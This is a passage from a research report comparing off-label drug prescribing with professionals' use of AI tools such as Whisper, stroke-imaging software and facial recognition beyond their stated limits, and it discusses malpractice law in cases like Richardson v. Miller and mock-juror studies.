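All three tests concern whether a drug works, so it isn't obvious why they should predict side effects. One possible reason is that doctors learn from trials which doses to give and which patients shouldn't take the drug. The way the study measured harm may also contribute. A patient with mild nausea may keep taking a drug that helps but stop taking one that doesn't, and the study would count the nausea only if the patient stopped. Some of the excess may therefore reflect a lack of benefit, which would still be a poor result for the patient, rather than greater toxicity.

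The two groups of patients may also have differed from the start. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* quotes the commentator Dreischulte, who expects patients on off-label drugs to be more vulnerable to side effects anyway and suggests this may be why trials excluded them. Some will have turned to an off-label drug because they had already reacted badly to an approved one. A count of a patient's illnesses measures neither difference well. But in Eguale's thesis, Quebec patients with other serious illnesses received slightly fewer off-label prescriptions than healthier ones, so general frailty may not explain much.

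Blankart and Lichtenberg found that people in the United States with more off-label prescriptions had worse health and higher medical costs. They call this a correlation, since severe illness could lead to both more off-label prescribing and worse outcomes. The evidence for children is weaker. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* cites a review that found no good answer to whether off-label use causes more adverse reactions, partly because researchers define off-label use differently.

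### Three drugs with different histories

An average combines off-label uses that had very different results. Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, went on sale in the United States in 2004 as a treatment for bowel cancer. It blocks the growth of blood vessels. In 2005 eye doctors began injecting small doses into the eyes of patients with wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels destroy central vision. The next year the FDA approved a related drug from the same company, ranibizumab, for that disease. Ranibizumab cost about $2,000 a dose and bevacizumab about $50, so the company had little reason to compare the two drugs.

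The US National Eye Institute paid for a comparison instead. The trial, CATT, enrolled about 1,200 patients and published its first results in 2011. After a year of monthly injections, patients on bevacizumab could read an average of 8.0 more letters on an eye chart than before, and those on ranibizumab 8.5, which made the two drugs equivalent by the trial's standard. More patients on bevacizumab had serious health problems of some kind (24 percent, against 19 percent on ranibizumab), but the trial could not establish whether the drug was the cause. The results confirmed what eye doctors had concluded about bevacizumab's effect on sight about six years earlier.

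By contrast, the off-label use of antipsychotics in dementia turned out to increase deaths. Doctors had long given these drugs, developed for schizophrenia, to calm agitated patients. In April 2005, after reviewing 17 placebo-controlled trials, the FDA warned that elderly dementia patients on the newer antipsychotics died at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of those on placebo. In a typical ten-week trial, about 4.5 percent of the treated patients died, compared with 2.6 percent of those on placebo. The agency required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and extended it to older antipsychotics in 2008.

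Doctors have kept prescribing antipsychotics to older patients despite the boxed warning about deaths. NEJM Clinician reports that 4 percent of Americans aged 65 and over received an antipsychotic prescription in 2024, up from 2.7 percent in 2015, and attributes about a third of the rise to pharmacies that serve long-term care. Some of these patients are severely agitated or psychotic, and their doctors may judge the risk worth taking. In 2023 the FDA approved one antipsychotic, brexpiprazole, for agitation in Alzheimer's disease, which made that use on-label, but it kept the boxed warning.

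Terbutaline, the asthma drug in the Tennessee lawsuit, was in dispute for more than thirty years. It can delay a premature birth for a day or two, long enough to give the mother steroids that help the baby's lungs mature. Some doctors also prescribed it for weeks, as tablets or through a pump, to stop labour from starting again, although trials had not shown that this worked. In February 2011, after reports of 16 mothers' deaths since 1976, the FDA required a boxed warning against injecting the drug for longer than 48 to 72 hours to treat premature labour, and against using the tablets for that purpose at all. The agency left brief, urgent use in hospital to the doctor's judgment.

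In all three cases, doctors began with a plausible idea and some encouraging experience. An eye doctor in 2005 could not have known from these alone that bevacizumab would succeed in a trial. Other plausible ideas failed badly. Eguale's thesis mentions tiagabine, an epilepsy drug that caused seizures in patients who took it for psychiatric conditions.

### Tighter rules, or leaving doctors alone

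Both sides in the debate over regulation have used the Quebec results. In a commentary reprinted in The Hospitalist, Chester Good and Walid Gellad, who work in the US veterans' health system, write that doctors who prescribe off-label often enter "an arena of the unknown". They argue that even off-label uses supported by trials have had less study of drug interactions and other safety questions than approval requires. They also doubt that many doctors have time to review the evidence.

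Randall Stafford, one of Radley's co-authors, adds that many doctors may not know whether a use is approved or how well researchers have studied it. If he is right, much off-label prescribing is not a considered judgment, which weakens the usual argument for deferring to doctors.

Some evidence suggests that rules can help. China's Physician Law of 2021 set conditions for off-label use, including supporting evidence. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites figures from one hospital's obstetrics department, where the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence among inpatients fell from 30 to 9 percent in a year. Without a comparison hospital, it is uncertain whether the law caused the drop.

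*Adverse Events More Common with Off-Label Drug Use* (Boggs, 2015) quotes a commentator who takes the opposite view, calling it "misguided" to regulate off-label use on the strength of these data and supporting "leaving doctors alone". The economist Alex Tabarrok, as summarised by Healthcare Economist, argues more generally that medical knowledge can change faster than labels, that the best approved treatment still fails some patients, and that approval of a new use is slow and expensive. Bradford and colleagues' finding that doctors prescribe off-label more when they have fewer approved options fits this account. Boggs also quotes Joshua Sharfstein of Johns Hopkins, whose main concern is that nobody at the FDA has weighed the benefits of an off-label use against its risks.

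The Quebec figures don't support restricting all off-label use, because a general restriction would also cover the fifth of off-label prescriptions with strong evidence, which showed no clear excess of harm. But the other four-fifths carried more risk. A rule against only unsupported uses would need a reliable list of them, and existing lists are crude. Vijay and colleagues point out that the FDA has approved escitalopram for generalised anxiety but not citalopram, a closely related drug. In Quebec, citalopram was the most common off-label drug for that condition, and none of its off-label use met the test for strong evidence. Its similarity to escitalopram still gives doctors some reason to prescribe it, so it would be odd to treat such a prescription like one with no rationale.

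Eguale and his supervisor, Robyn Tamblyn, propose a milder approach, in which electronic records would show doctors a drug's approval status and the quality of the evidence when they prescribe it, and track what happens next. McGill University's *BEWARE* quotes Tamblyn as asking doctors for "cautious prescribing" where strong evidence is lacking. This seems the best supported of the proposals, since it addresses doctors' lack of information and leaves the decision with them.

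### From drugs to other technologies

The 44 percent figure cannot be used to estimate the risk of AI or any other technology. It reflects the side effects of the particular drugs that Quebec doctors prescribed, and it compares off-label use with approved use of the same kind of product. A general-purpose AI model has no approved medical use as a baseline. The study also relied on patients and doctors to notice a reaction and connect it with the drug. A wrong answer from an AI system may cause a missed diagnosis that nobody traces to the system, so a similar count of AI harms would probably miss more of them.

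The prescribing patterns are a better guide to AI use than the numbers themselves, but they are only a guide. Doctors prescribed off-label most where there were few approved options, usually without strong evidence, and many continued after an official warning. Other professionals could well do the same with an AI tool that is easy to access and often useful. The Quebec results also suggest that they should ask who has tested a particular use, and with what result, before relying on whether the vendor lists it.

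## How often do professionals use AI beyond its stated limits, and with what results?

No study measures how much professional use of AI falls outside vendors' stated limits. Surveys show that many doctors and lawyers now use general-purpose models at work, but the surveys did not ask about limits. Reporters, researchers and regulators have documented cases in which professionals exceeded a particular limit, sometimes with serious results, but nobody has counted how often professionals did the same things without harm.

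### How many doctors and lawyers use general-purpose models

By early 2026, 72 percent of American physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The association's headline figure of 81 percent is higher because it includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common task was summarising research and standards of care (39 percent), and 17 percent used AI to help with diagnosis. The association did not separate chatbots from specialised medical software, so its figures don't measure how many doctors consult ChatGPT.

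*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,005 British family doctors in January 2025. A quarter had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of these 249 users, 71 percent used ChatGPT, 27 percent sought a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), and 24 percent sought treatment options. About one in fifteen of all the doctors surveyed had therefore used generative AI for diagnosis. The doctors were volunteers from a website for doctors, and the figures are now nearly two years old.

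More recent surveys also suggest that general AI tools are more widely used than medical ones. In the British Society for Rheumatology's survey, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 45 percent of 173 respondents used ChatGPT, while 2 percent used AI decision-support systems and 2 percent used AI diagnostic tools. The publisher Elsevier surveyed doctors and nurses around the world for *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026). About half used AI for work, and 56 percent of those used general tools frequently or always. The share who used tools made for clinicians that often was 34 percent, up from 22 percent in 2025.

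AI use has grown faster among lawyers. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62 percent of attorneys used AI, up from 30 percent in 2024. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 63 percent of those attorneys, or about four in ten respondents. Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular legal product, was used by 30 percent of AI users. The most common task was legal research.

A national survey by 8am, a legal software company, found that 69 percent of legal professionals used general-purpose AI for work in autumn 2025, up from 31 percent a year before (LawNext, 2026). About a third of the respondents were paralegals or support staff, and most of the lawyers worked alone or in very small firms. Of all respondents, 43 percent said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one.

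### What the surveys leave out

These figures can't be converted into a rate of use beyond stated limits, because the rate depends on which limit is meant. Most of the use in the surveys could comply with OpenAI's rule that a licensed professional must be suitably involved. But if every task that the vendor has not tested counts as outside the limits, the share could be very large. Measuring the rate would require asking professionals which model they used, for what task, and whether they checked the answer.

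The closest existing measure is of health workers' use of AI tools that their employers have not authorised. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for healthcare, surveyed 518 American health professionals and administrators. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17 percent had used such a tool, and that one in ten respondents had done so for direct patient care. These figures do not measure use beyond a vendor's limits, because a hospital may ban a tool for a use that its vendor allows, or buy one for a use that its developer warned against.

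### Whisper in the consulting room

Whisper is a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". The card also warns that transcripts may contain text that nobody spoke, which OpenAI attributes to the model predicting the next word as well as transcribing the sound. OpenAI urges users to test the model thoroughly in their own setting before using it there, and acknowledges that it cannot hold people to "intended" uses once the model is released. Anyone may download Whisper under a standard open-source licence, so the warning is advice rather than a condition of use.

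Hospitals adopted Whisper anyway, through other companies' products. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, Associated Press, October 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients, and Nabla estimated that it had been used in 7 million visits.

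Whether this went beyond the limit is debatable. A transcript is not a decision, and Nabla had given Whisper further training on medical language, much as the card suggests. But other doctors may rely on the notes when choosing treatment, so an invented symptom or drug could do harm long after the visit.

The best-known error rate comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The study used nearly 40 hours of recorded research interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they flagged segments where the two transcripts differed and the output was longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

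The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent, about one for every 13 minutes of audio. Most of the other text was highly accurate. They judged 38 percent of the inventions harmful because they added violence, false associations such as a made-up health condition, or false authority such as a link to a website. One speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper's transcript added that he had killed a number of people. The method would miss any invention that was identical in both transcriptions, so the true rate may have been higher.

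Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, which are common in aphasia. A stroke clinic might therefore see more errors than most clinics. But the 1.4 percent figure cannot simply be applied to Nabla's 7 million visits, because Koenecke and colleagues tested the 2023 version of Whisper on research interviews, not Nabla's modified version in a clinic.

Burke and Schellmann also quote developers who found invented text much more often, including one who found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower figure, because a long transcript has many more chances to contain an error than a single sentence does. Schellmann was also one of the researchers on *Careless Whisper*, so the news report and the study are not independent.

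The effect on patients is unknown. Nabla deleted the audio, citing data safety, so no one could compare a note with what the patient had said. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note. A doctor would probably notice "hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that Whisper invented while transcribing one recording, but might well miss an invented symptom that sounded plausible at the end of a busy day.

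Researchers have since found the same weakness in later versions of Whisper. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues played recordings without speech to large-v3, which wrote text for 87 percent of them. They cut this to 27 percent by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test of the same version on other recordings, where the rate was 40 percent. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of sounds. Neither test resembles a consultation, which is mostly speech.

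The problem may also affect other products. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's own transcripts. A hospital that avoids Whisper could still buy a tool trained on its errors.

### Stroke software that doctors took for a diagnosis

The Whisper warning was a developer's advice about a general-purpose model, but the FDA itself issued a warning about stroke-imaging software, whose intended use it had reviewed. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, discusses software that looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. The FDA did not name any companies that sell such software, but Fierce Biotech gives Viz.ai and RapidAI as examples.

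Like Brainomix 360, the software only flags suspicious scans for earlier review and leaves the rest in the queue. The FDA warned that the absence of a flag does not rule out a blockage, and that a product may not have been designed to check every artery in the brain. A doctor who treats an unflagged scan as normal could therefore miss a stroke that the software was not designed to detect.

The agency wrote that "information from real-world use" suggested that providers might not know this. So Kim's worry that doctors will gradually come to treat a stroke alert as a diagnosis was already a practical concern in 2022. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* quotes a physician, Vivek Bansal, who suggests that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do what is best for the patient under severe time pressure.

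The FDA's letter is good evidence that the agency saw a problem, but not of how large the problem was. The FDA did not report how many hospitals had misused the software or whether any patient had been harmed, only that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. In July 2023 it added a new study, which it had funded, of how such software performs in practice, and left its recommendations unchanged. The FDA had already said in the original letter, 15 months earlier, that providers may not know the software's intended use, although AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* presents the new study as the evidence for this.

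### Adult software on children's scans

Makers have developed and tested most imaging AI on adults. A hospital that runs such software on a child's scan is in the same position as a paediatrician who prescribes a drug tested only on adults. None of the surveys above measured how often this happens, and the published evidence covers accuracy, not patient injuries.

Hyun Joo Shin and colleagues in South Korea tested software approved for adults on more than 2,000 children's chest X-rays from 2021 and compared its findings with a paediatric radiologist's. They reported the results in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults for the interpretation of pediatric chest radiographs* (2022). The software was about 97 percent accurate, but only after the researchers excluded children aged two or younger and its judgments about enlarged hearts. Babies' X-rays differ from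 adults' because a healthy baby's heart takes up more of the chest and the thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, can look like an abnormal mass.

The word "adult" on a label was therefore of little use to doctors in judging how well the product would work on a ten-year-old, but quite useful for a newborn. The study covered one product at one time, so another product might fail at a different age or on a different finding.

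Some makers have since tested their software on children and obtained clearance for pediatric use. For example, the FDA first cleared BoneView, a fracture-detection program from the French company Gleamer, for adults only, then cleared it for children over two in 2023. As with mavacamten, the use went from off-label to on-label once the maker had supplied evidence.

### Police and facial recognition

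Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Vendors such as Clearview AI tell police that a match is only a lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence. If the culprit is not in the database, the software may still return the person who looks most like him.

Robert Williams was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used facial recognition to match a blurry image from the security video to an old driving licence photo of Williams. They sent the match to Detroit police with a prominent notice that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. Detroit officers then showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the video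 but not the theft. She picked him out, and in January 2020 the police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up did not provide the independent confirmation that the warning required, though it appeared to. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the photos with the same video was likely to choose him too.

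Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one. Other forces continued to make such arrests. In *Arrested by AI* (January 2025), The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without other evidence linking them to the crime. The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States.

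This is the only one of the four cases with identifiable victims and a clear link between the ignored warning and the harm. A wrongly arrested person knows that something has gone wrong and may have an alibi to prove it, whereas a patient whose notes contain an invented symptom may never find out. The eight wrongful arrests are only those that came to light, and most police forces do not publish how often they search or how many matches prove correct.

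### When systems do better than their documents suggest

Stated limits can also lag behind what AI can do. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83 percent of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. If the advantage held for real patients, a doctor would make more mistakes by refusing to consult such a system because no regulator had authorised it for diagnosis.

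It is uncertain whether the simulation result would carry over to real patients. In a simulation, the answers come from a written case, and a doctor has already chosen which facts to include. Real patients forget things and describe them badly, and test results can be late or wrong.

Journal cases are also unusual. They are hard cases that somebody eventually solved, so there is always a disease to find. Most people who visit a family doctor have something common or nothing serious, and a system that is good at rare diseases might send too many of them for tests. The system kept a large lead on the more ordinary emergency cases, which partly answers this objection.

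The physicians' score also doesn't measure the success rate of ordinary medicine, because a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. The study compared the AI with doctors, but in a clinic a doctor would use the AI and might reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Only a trial that follows real patients could show whether they do better when their doctors use AI. Still, a direct comparison with physicians is stronger evidence than the encouraging experience that led to many off-label drug uses, and ignoring it would be unreasonable.

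Professionals who already use general-purpose models mostly report that the models help. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 71 percent of users said the tools reduced their workload. LawNext reports that a third of those in the 8am survey said AI had improved the quality of their work even when it saved no time. People can judge their own workload fairly well, but they judge the quality of their work less reliably because they do not see the errors they have missed.

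### How this compares with the drug record

Researchers have been able to estimate the off-label share of prescriptions, though from imperfect data, because every prescription leaves a record. But a conversation with a chatbot may leave no trace in the patient's file, especially if the employer has not approved the tool. Without knowing the total number of uses, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the known failures. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, for example, but no one knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

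Outcome data are even scarcer. None of the four AI cases includes a comparison of use inside and outside the stated limits, like the one Eguale and colleagues made for drugs in Quebec. To make one, researchers would need to know which version of a model the professional used, for what task, what it answered, what the professional then did, and how the patient or client fared. This information is often split, with vendors holding the first part and hospitals the last.

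Reporting channels exist for only some AI tools. Makers of cleared devices and the hospitals that use them must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors can submit voluntary reports through its MedWatch programme. Device reporting rules do not cover chatbots or transcription tools that are not legally medical devices. Police departments have no equivalent national body to which they can report problems with AI.

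Even where a reporting channel exists, someone will report a problem only if they suspect the product. When a patient's stroke goes unnoticed for an hour, a busy team may blame itself and not think to report the software that didn't flag it.

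## When is a professional who goes beyond the limits negligent?

In most American courts, a doctor who departs from a drug's label is not negligent for that reason alone. The patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The label can help prove that the doctor fell below the standard, but courts disagree about how much. *Richardson v. Miller*, the terbutaline case, sets out the disagreement in detail. It also deals with a private company's own rules for its product, which resemble an AI vendor's documents more closely than a drug label does.

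### Richardson v. Miller

Cynthia Richardson went into labour on 24 June 1993, about five weeks early. She had complained of palpitations and shortness of breath in January, but a cardiologist had found only benign changes in her heart rhythm. Her doctor, James Miller, first tried to stop the labour with magnesium sulphate. When that had little effect, he prescribed oral terbutaline, although it was approved for asthma and its label warned against using it to stop labour.

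After two doses, Richardson woke in the night with a "horrible pain" in her chest and refused a third. By morning the pain had eased but the contractions continued. Miller suggested a pump that would deliver smaller, timed doses under the skin. Richardson may not have understood that the pump would contain the drug she had just refused. Miller had little experience with the method beyond a 1989 seminar, some articles and a conversation with a manufacturer's representative. The supplier, Tokos Medical Corporation, sent a nurse, who set the dose after consulting a company pharmacist but did not speak to Miller.

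The pump ran for about 48 hours. On the afternoon of 27 June, a few hours after the contractions stopped, Richardson had a heart attack. She gave birth to a healthy boy that night, and days later surgeons repaired a tear in her coronary artery.

Richardson and her husband sued Miller and Tokos. At the trial in 1996, they argued that Miller should have stopped terbutaline after the chest pain and should not have ordered the pump. They no longer argued that he had been negligent to try the drug. The trial judge barred all mention of off-label use, including the label's warning, and the jury found for Miller and Tokos. In August 2000 the Tennessee Court of Appeals vacated the verdict and ordered a new trial, because the jury should have heard this evidence.

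Ben Cantrell, one of the three judges on the Tennessee Court of Appeals panel, dissented. He thought the label was relevant only to whether Miller should have used the drug at all. That was no longer in dispute, and all the experts agreed that doctors commonly gave terbutaline to stop labour. The majority replied that the label gave no dose or method for this use, so Miller needed to explain how he had chosen his. A stronger reply is that the label listed a poor supply of blood to the heart among the drug's possible harms, and chest pain is the classic symptom of that. A jury that knew of the warning could reasonably have concluded that Miller should have stopped the drug when the pain began.

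The majority also held that doctors who prescribe off-label have a responsibility to be well informed about the drug. Since the label doesn't tell them how to use it for the new purpose, they must find out from colleagues, continuing education, case studies in journals or clinical results from other countries. In May 1993, for example, an FDA advisory committee had concluded that intravenous terbutaline had an acceptable balance of risk and benefit for brief treatment in pregnancies of up to 33 weeks. Richardson was about 35 weeks pregnant. Few doctors would have heard of the committee's view within a month, but a well-informed doctor would look for evidence of this kind.

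### What a label proves

A minority of courts treat the label alone as enough for a prima facie case of negligence, which the doctor must then answer. The Tennessee court cited four such decisions, issued between 1970 and 1982, one by a federal appeals court and the others from Illinois, Minnesota and South Dakota. These courts reason that a drug's maker knows better than anyone how to use it properly. Most courts admit the label only alongside expert testimony on the standard of care. Tennessee adopted this majority rule, citing decisions from ten other jurisdictions, including California, New York and New Jersey. A patient with the label but no expert on the standard of care can therefore reach a jury under the minority rule but generally not under the majority rule.

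The Tennessee court gave four reasons for following the majority, and some apply better to AI than others. One was that if the label alone could prove negligence, drug makers would set the standard of care in place of the medical profession. The concern is greater with AI vendors because they can rewrite their limits whenever they like. In early 2024, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, told Stanford's medical blog that ChatGPT's terms ruled out using it for decisions that could affect a person's safety, including medical ones. OpenAI's current policy allows tailored medical advice if a licensed professional is suitably involved. If such terms defined negligence, a doctor who consulted ChatGPT about a diagnosis in early 2024 would have been presumed negligent, while one who did so today would not, even if both checked the answer equally well.

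The court also pointed out that makers write labels for doctors, so jurors may need an expert to explain them. Some AI documents are easier to read. A juror can understand OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", but may still need an expert to explain whether drafting a doctor's notes counts as one. A table of test results would need more explanation, perhaps from one witness who knows medicine and another who knows machine learning.

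Another reason was that drug makers write labels to satisfy the FDA, promote the drug and limit their own liability, not to define good medical care. The same is true of an AI vendor's general disclaimer, but less true of a warning about a particular failure. A doctor who ignored test results showing that a model often failed on patients like hers would find it much harder to justify her decision than one who ignored a general disclaimer.

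Finally, lawyers can't cross-examine a label or a model card, but they can question the people who wrote it. The Richardsons had planned to call a witness from Ciba-Geigy, terbutaline's manufacturer, to explain where the warning came from, and a patient could call an employee of an AI vendor. If the vendor still offered the same version of the model, experts could also enter the patient's details again. The answers might vary, so this would show how the model tends to respond but not necessarily which answer the doctor received.

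The minority's argument that the maker knows best is reasonable for a cleared AI device, which its maker built for one medical task. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, whose vendor may know little about how well it works in, say, dermatology.

Tokos's own protocols resemble a model card more than terbutaline's label does, because they were a company's internal rules rather than FDA-approved text. They "strongly recommended" a recent electrocardiogram before a patient started on the pump. Nobody ordered one for Richardson, and the Tokos nurse testified that she had not thought it necessary. The court treated the protocols much like the label. They did not set the standard of care by themselves, but they could help the jury decide whether Miller had been negligent. A Tennessee judge would probably admit a model card on the same terms.

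Tokos could not produce the form on which its nurse had assessed Richardson, and said that someone must have misfiled it or it had got lost in the post. The court held that jurors who did not believe this could infer that the form would have damaged Tokos's case. If a doctor deleted a chatbot conversation about a patient who later sued, jurors might be allowed to draw the same inference.

### Expert evidence without an established practice

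The majority rule depends on experts who can testify to the standard of care. With drugs, they can usually draw on decades of practice. With AI, there may be no settled practice to describe, because many professionals started using it only recently and use it for different tasks. If the standard of care meant whatever doctors customarily do, an expert could say little about when a doctor should rely on a chatbot.

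In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement of the law of medical malpractice. Restatements don't bind courts, but courts often cite them. The new definition, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog (2025), says reasonable care is the care that comparable providers regard as competent in circumstances like the defendant's, which is not always the care they provide.

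*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that under the restatement, custom remains relevant but no longer binds the jury. Prevailing practice is usually competent, according to the restatement's comments, but a patient can argue that a common practice is obsolete and that doctors no longer regard it as competent. Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the change, argues that it is less radical than it looks. By 2000 about 40 percent of states already used the language of reasonable care. In many of the others, courts let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without saying how common it was, often because patients differ too much for a prevailing practice to exist.

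The same approach would work for AI. An expert could testify that a competent doctor would have checked a model's suggested dose against a standard reference, even if no one knows how many doctors do so. Jurors could not invent their own standard, because the restatement still requires expert testimony in most cases. The restatement also calls *Helling v. Carey* (1974) "anomalous". In that case, the Washington Supreme Court found an eye doctor negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

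Two other provisions of the restatement could matter for AI. When judging a doctor's care, a court may consider what the doctor has told patients or the public about his or her skill, so a clinic that advertised expert AI diagnosis could be held to that claim. The restatement also gives practice guidelines from authoritative bodies a special role. Evidence that a doctor followed one is enough for a jury to find the care adequate, but doesn't require that finding. A patient can't use a departure from a guideline to establish negligence. A medical society's guideline on AI could therefore protect doctors who followed it, but a vendor's usage policy probably could not, because a software company is not an authority on medical care. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, note that the restatement leaves open questions about guidelines of varying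 quality.

Peters expects the new standard to be safer for doctors who adopt scientifically defensible innovations, because under the old one they risked liability merely for being ahead of their colleagues. The new standard should also help a doctor who has good evidence for using AI beyond its stated limits, but not one who does so only for convenience.

Courts have had little time to apply the restatement. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, no known reported opinion had examined it as of March 2025. The restatement also covers only medicine. As Peters notes, the Institute's restatement for lawyers still defines ordinary care by normal professional practice, and many law firms have yet to decide what their normal practice is for AI.

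### When staying within the limits is negligent

An off-label use can become so well established that a doctor may be negligent for not offering it. The Tennessee court acknowledged that off-label use sometimes defines the standard of care. It also mentioned two patients, in North Carolina and Arizona, who had sued their doctors in the 1980s for not giving them terbutaline to stop labour, the same use that harmed Richardson.

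A lawyer for drug and device makers who blogs as Bexis lists many more decisions that recognise off-label use as good practice. In the most direct, *Gajewsky v. Ning* (2008), a Louisiana appeals court upheld a defence verdict in a malpractice case based on testimony that an off-label use was the standard of care. Many of the others are about insurance cover or drug promotion, so their remarks on the standard of care count for less. Bexis also cites *Wilhoit v. Boehringer Ingelheim* (2009), in which a federal judge called the idea that an off-label prescription is in itself a breach of duty "utterly without basis in fact or law".

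Outside medicine, courts have long held that following custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". The restatement brings medicine closer to this rule, so doctors who keep to an AI system's stated limits could eventually face a similar argument.

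A chapter in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) uses a hypothetical case to show how that might happen. A doctor is treating a patient with chronic migraine. The standard treatment is "Oldrug". "Newdrug" is approved only for cancer patients. Observational studies suggest that it works well for migraine, but it can have severe side effects. An AI system in the patient's electronic record recommends one of the two drugs. There are eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the recommendation matches standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

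The chapter argues that, under present law, a doctor who prescribes Oldrug will usually escape liability, even if the AI correctly recommended Newdrug and the patient suffers as a result. A doctor who prescribes Newdrug and harms the patient will probably be liable, whatever the AI recommended. The law therefore encourages doctors to follow AI advice only when it confirms what they would have done anyway.

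Both results could change if following AI advice became part of the standard of care. The chapter predicts that this will happen at different times in different specialties, and that FDA clearance, practice guidelines and the views of medical societies will contribute. Many courts also protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even if that practice is dated. Doctors who avoid AI can rely on this rule for now, and doctors who follow AI advice could rely on it once enough of their colleagues do the same.

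A doctor who declines to ask a general-purpose model for a diagnosis is therefore unlikely to be negligent today. Microsoft's results for MAI-DxO, for example, come from simulated patients, so an expert would struggle to argue that every competent doctor must use such a system. That argument would be much stronger after a trial in which real patients did better when their doctors used one. A patient's lawyer could then say that the doctor had ignored an available and proven check, and a vendor's outdated disclaimer would do little to excuse the doctor.

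### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors also have to consider how jurors will react. Researchers have studied this by asking members of the public to judge invented cases. The newest of these experiments, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave 199 Americans two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm, such as a dangerous weight-loss plan. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

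At first, 36 percent of the participants assigned some blame to the AI. In the second round, part of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure. None of the stories concerned a doctor's malpractice, but a professional who relied on a chatbot would be its user, and jurors might give the professional some of the blame they would otherwise give the chatbot.

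Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The final analysis included 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

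| AI's advice and the doctor's response | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

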